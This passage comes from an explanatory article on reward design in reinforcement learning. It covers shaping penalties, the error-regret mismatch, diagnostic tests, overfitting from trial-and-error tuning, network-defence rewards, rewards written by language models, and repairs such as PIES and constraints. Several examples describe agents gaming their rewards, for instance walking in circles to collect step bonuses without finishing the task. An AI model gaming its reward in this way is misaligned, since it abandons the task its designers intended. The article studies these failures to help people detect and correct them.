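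Both measures need the true reward for comparison, so they are most useful in experiments where researchers already know it. A later paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), instead proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of paths agrees with a person's. In its user study, practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of someone else, with three kinds of assistance. A sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them.

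Agreement can be high even when the two best paths are in the wrong order. For example, twelve paths form 66 pairs: the path with the sub-task, the path that finishes at once, and ten paths that wander for 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 steps before finishing without the sub-task. With the penalty of 5 per step, only one pair is in the wrong order. Agreements minus disagreements, as a share of all pairs, is 64/66, or 0.97. But the wrong pair contains the two best paths, and the regret is still 16.

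A small average error in a learned reward is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 episodes, and the agent does the sub-task in only one of them. The learned reward is correct everywhere except at the end of that episode, where it gives 10 instead of 30. The average error over the 1,004 transitions in the data is 20/1,004, or about 0.02. Yet an agent that maximises the learned reward skips the sub-task and loses 16.

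*The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Abate and colleagues, 2024) calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to distribution shift, because optimising a policy moves it away from the situations that dominate the data. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. In the example, an average error below 16/1,004, or about 0.016, is low enough, because the errors on the two paths could then not add up to 16. If the sub-task appeared once in a million episodes, the average error would have to be about a thousand times smaller. A designer who wants to know whether a learned reward undervalues a rare sub-task would do better to collect more examples of that sub-task than to lower the average error on everything else.

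### Checks on a trained agent

Once training has begun, the simplest precaution is to record the true return separately from the shaped return. Suppose the agent at the exit starts by doing the sub-task half the time. Its average shaped return is 8 and its average true return is 18. As it learns to finish at once, the shaped return rises to 10 and the true return falls to 10. A designer who plots only the shaped return sees steady progress. Only three of the eight closely studied driving papers with shaping reported any return. Knox and colleagues point out that other measures, such as the number of collisions, do not show whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

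A more direct test is to force the agent to do the sub-task and see whether the true return rises. The shaped return then helps to explain the result:

| True return when forced | Shaped return when forced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The reward undervalues the sub-task |
| Higher | Higher | The agent has not finished learning |
| Lower | Lower | Skipping is right, or the agent does the sub-task badly |
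| Lower | Higher | The reward overvalues the sub-task |

The agent at the exit fits the first row. With a penalty of 5 per step, the designer only has to force the first step, because the agent then continues by itself. If the penalty is above 9, the agent would turn back after one step, so the designer has to force the second step too.

An agent that has always skipped a sub-task may have little practice at completing it. If forcing it into the sub-task lowers its true return, the designer can train it for a while from starting points inside the sub-task and repeat the test. Knox and colleagues describe a related check that doesn't need this practice. The designer takes a recorded path with an undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates both returns. If the original path has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

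The designer can also vary the weight of the shaping reward. Training at penalties of 0, 2.5, 5 and 10 per step gives true returns of 26, 26, 10 and 10, so the switching point lies between 2.5 and 5. Testing only 5 and 10 would suggest that the penalty has no effect. A larger weight can never raise the true return of a perfect optimiser, so if the true return rises with the weight, the shaping must be helping the agent to learn.

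*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and that also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Without the bonus, the agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes at the end of training. With the bonus, it succeeded in 100% at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. The larger weights prevented learning within 3,000 episodes, but they may not have changed the optimal policy, because the bonus shrinks as states become familiar.

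### Tuning by trial and error

A designer who runs these tests will be tempted to keep adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well. This seems to be common. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had used trial and error. The final reward may suit only the algorithm, training settings and training length used during the adjustments, and fail when any of them changes.

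In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that a designer can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, one pair at a time. This led to rewards that specified the wrong task, because the agent maximises the total reward.

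The Hungry-Thirsty environment shows how a reward can come to undervalue a sub-task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes it as an environment where practitioners struggle. The agent has to eat, but eating fails while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so the sub-task of drinking matters only because it lets the agent eat.

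Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. These values look sensible relative to one another. But if an agent going back and forth between food and water spends 40% of its steps in the first state, 20% in the second and 40% in the third, it earns 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 per step, the same as it would earn by staying at the water and never eating. If the designer raises the reward for being only hungry to 0.6, staying at the water earns 0.6 per step and going back and forth earns 0.52, so an agent that maximises this reward never eats.

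Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, or change the true reward after the agent's behaviour reveals something about what the designer wants.

### Five rewards for defending a network

A designer can compare very different rewards by using a measure of success that is separate from the rewards. Bates and colleagues did this with simulated computer networks of 2 to 50 machines. They trained agents with five reward functions, running each training setup 25 times and testing every finished policy over 1,000 episodes. Their ground-truth score, where lower is better, is the largest number of machines the attacker controls at any moment within a step, averaged over steps. They count within the step because an attacker can seize a machine and lose it again before the simulator calculates the reward.

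The table gives the average scores in this simulator, Yawning Titan, and in MiniCAGE, a more realistic one with 13 machines. The descriptions are for Yawning Titan. MiniCAGE used similar rewards, and its standard reward is in the last row.

| Reward per step | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
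| −1 if all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| The same, with penalties for defensive actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In Yawning Titan, the reward without penalties on actions did no better than the one in the last row, so the penalties do not seem to explain the poor result. Results for the fourth reward suggest that the agents had trouble learning an optimal policy. When the attacker moves first, the defender can restore each machine as soon as the attacker takes it, so no machine is compromised at the end of any step. This gives the highest possible return under both the first and the fourth reward. On the network of 50 machines, all 25 agents trained on the first reward found an optimal policy, but none of the 25 trained on the fourth did.

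In MiniCAGE, agents with the first reward restored machines less often than agents with the standard reward, even though restoring carried no penalty. So a designer does not always need a penalty to prevent waste. But the first reward had a drawback that the average score does not show. The attacker disrupted the network's most important server 0.28 times per episode under the first reward, compared with 0.03 under the standard one. However, it gained full control of machines in the most sensitive part of the network 0.33 times per episode under the first reward, compared with 8.12 under the standard one.

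Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal, provided the agent receives them often enough to learn. They do not claim that this works everywhere. Their episodes start with a clean network, so the agent begins at or near the goal. An agent that must complete a long sub-task before its first reward would find it harder to learn.

### Rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues studied shaping rewards written by a language model. The model received a description of the task and wrote the reward as a short program, which was then used to train an agent. In the iterative version, the agent first trained for 500 episodes, and the model used the results to revise its program, up to three times. The table gives the success rates on four grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

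| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the first task, one program gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as a final reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. To detect this, Wang and colleagues check whether the average shaped return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. If both are true, the revision request includes a warning to the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task.

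The rule is unreliable. In a test with three runs per condition, removing the rule raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. The simulated running task has no point at which the robot succeeds, so the success rate was always zero, while the return was around 2,000. This triggered the warning every time, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

The rule would also miss the agent at the exit if success meant reaching the end of the task, because that agent always finishes. A second rule flags shaping as too weak when both the return and the success rate are below 0.1. A penalty so heavy that the agent gives up would also put both figures below 0.1, so the model might receive the wrong diagnosis. Neither rule replaces comparing the true and shaped returns.

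How much the revisions themselves helped is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also compared first and revised attempts that had the same full instructions and list of common mistakes, using three language models on two tasks. The average improved with revision in five of the six comparisons, by 0.1 to 15.7 percentage points, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Repeating the standard procedure on the corridor task with three to five runs gave averages from 35% to 71%, compared with 86.7% over the original ten runs. A designer who tries each version of a reward only once or twice could easily pick the wrong one.

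### Comparing the repairs

The simplest repair is to remove the added term, or the part of it that does not reflect a real cost. The optimal policy is then correct, but the agent loses any help the term gave. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, removing shaping reduces success on the larger key-and-door task from as much as 100% to 2.3%, but on the four-room task the agent does better with no shaping than with any of the shaping rewards they tried.

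Converting the shaping term into a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged and keeps some of the term's guidance. But the designer has to find a suitable potential, and a penalty in this form can no longer discourage waste, because the agent gets it all back. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from any advice a person can write as a reward. They claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same if the learned potential started at zero.

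Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that shaping with a potential learned from advice does not always preserve the optimal policy. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the values of different actions by different amounts. To undo the shift, the agent has to add the current potential, which is no longer zero, back to the action values whenever it chooses an action. They tested the method on a grid of four squares with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Without the correction, the agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The corrected agent did, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice.

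Behboudian and colleagues' own method, PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), leaves the reward alone and lets the advice fade out. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q for the true return and A for the total advice it expects to collect, and usually picks the action with the highest

Q + ξA

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. If the advice is the penalty of 5 per step, the sub-task at the exit is worth 26 − 20ξ and finishing at once is worth 10. An agent with accurate estimates therefore chooses the sub-task once ξ falls below 0.8. With C = 50, that happens after about ten episodes. With a penalty of 40 per step, the agent would not choose the sub-task until ξ fell below 0.1, after about 45 episodes.

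In the four-square grid, PIES reached the optimal policy with both good and bad advice. It also learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20 by 20 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C by trying several values, and the best value in the small grid was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad, so a designer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess. An agent that rarely tried the sub-task while the advice was strong may also still have a poor estimate of its value after the advice is gone.

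Knox and colleagues suggest a similar schedule for a penalty that reflects real harm. Under a realistic collision penalty, a learner that still drives badly may get the most reward by staying parked, but then it never improves. They propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better.

A program can also learn the weight of the shaping reward. An inner loop trains the agent on R + wF, and an outer loop adjusts w to raise the true return. Hu and colleagues developed this approach in 2020. The outer loop needs a true return that it can measure and enough training to estimate how w affects it. If the agent at the exit is already a perfect optimiser, reducing w from 1 to 0.9 changes nothing, because its behaviour doesn't change until w reaches 0.8. If the agent still explores, the same reduction can change how often it does the sub-task. For example,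 if it does the sub-task in 12% of episodes at w = 1 and 27% at w = 0.9, its average true return rises by 0.15 × 16 = 2.4, so the outer loop keeps lowering w.

When a penalty is meant to limit how many extra steps the agent takes, the designer can replace it with a constraint, so that the agent maximises the true return while keeping the average number of extra steps within a set limit. The three sub-tasks from earlier need four steps each and have net gains of 2, 6 and 16. With a limit of 8 steps, the agent does the two best ones and gets a true return of 32. With a limit of 6, it always does the best one and does the second-best in half of the episodes, for an average true return of 29.

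A common way to train such an agent is to have the program adjust a per-step penalty, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below. With a limit of 6 steps, the penalty settles at 1.5, the switching point of the second sub-task. Unlike a fixed penalty, the limit has the same effect if someone rescales the rewards. If every true reward is divided by ten, a fixed penalty of 1 per step, which used to remove only the least valuable sub-task, removes all three, while a limit of 8 steps still allows the best two.

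The designer still has to choose the limit and whether it applies on average or to every episode, as the budgets for tool calls did. An average limit of 3 steps lets the agent do the best sub-task in three episodes out of four and get a true return of 22, while a limit of 3 steps in every episode prevents it from doing any sub-task, however much it is worth.
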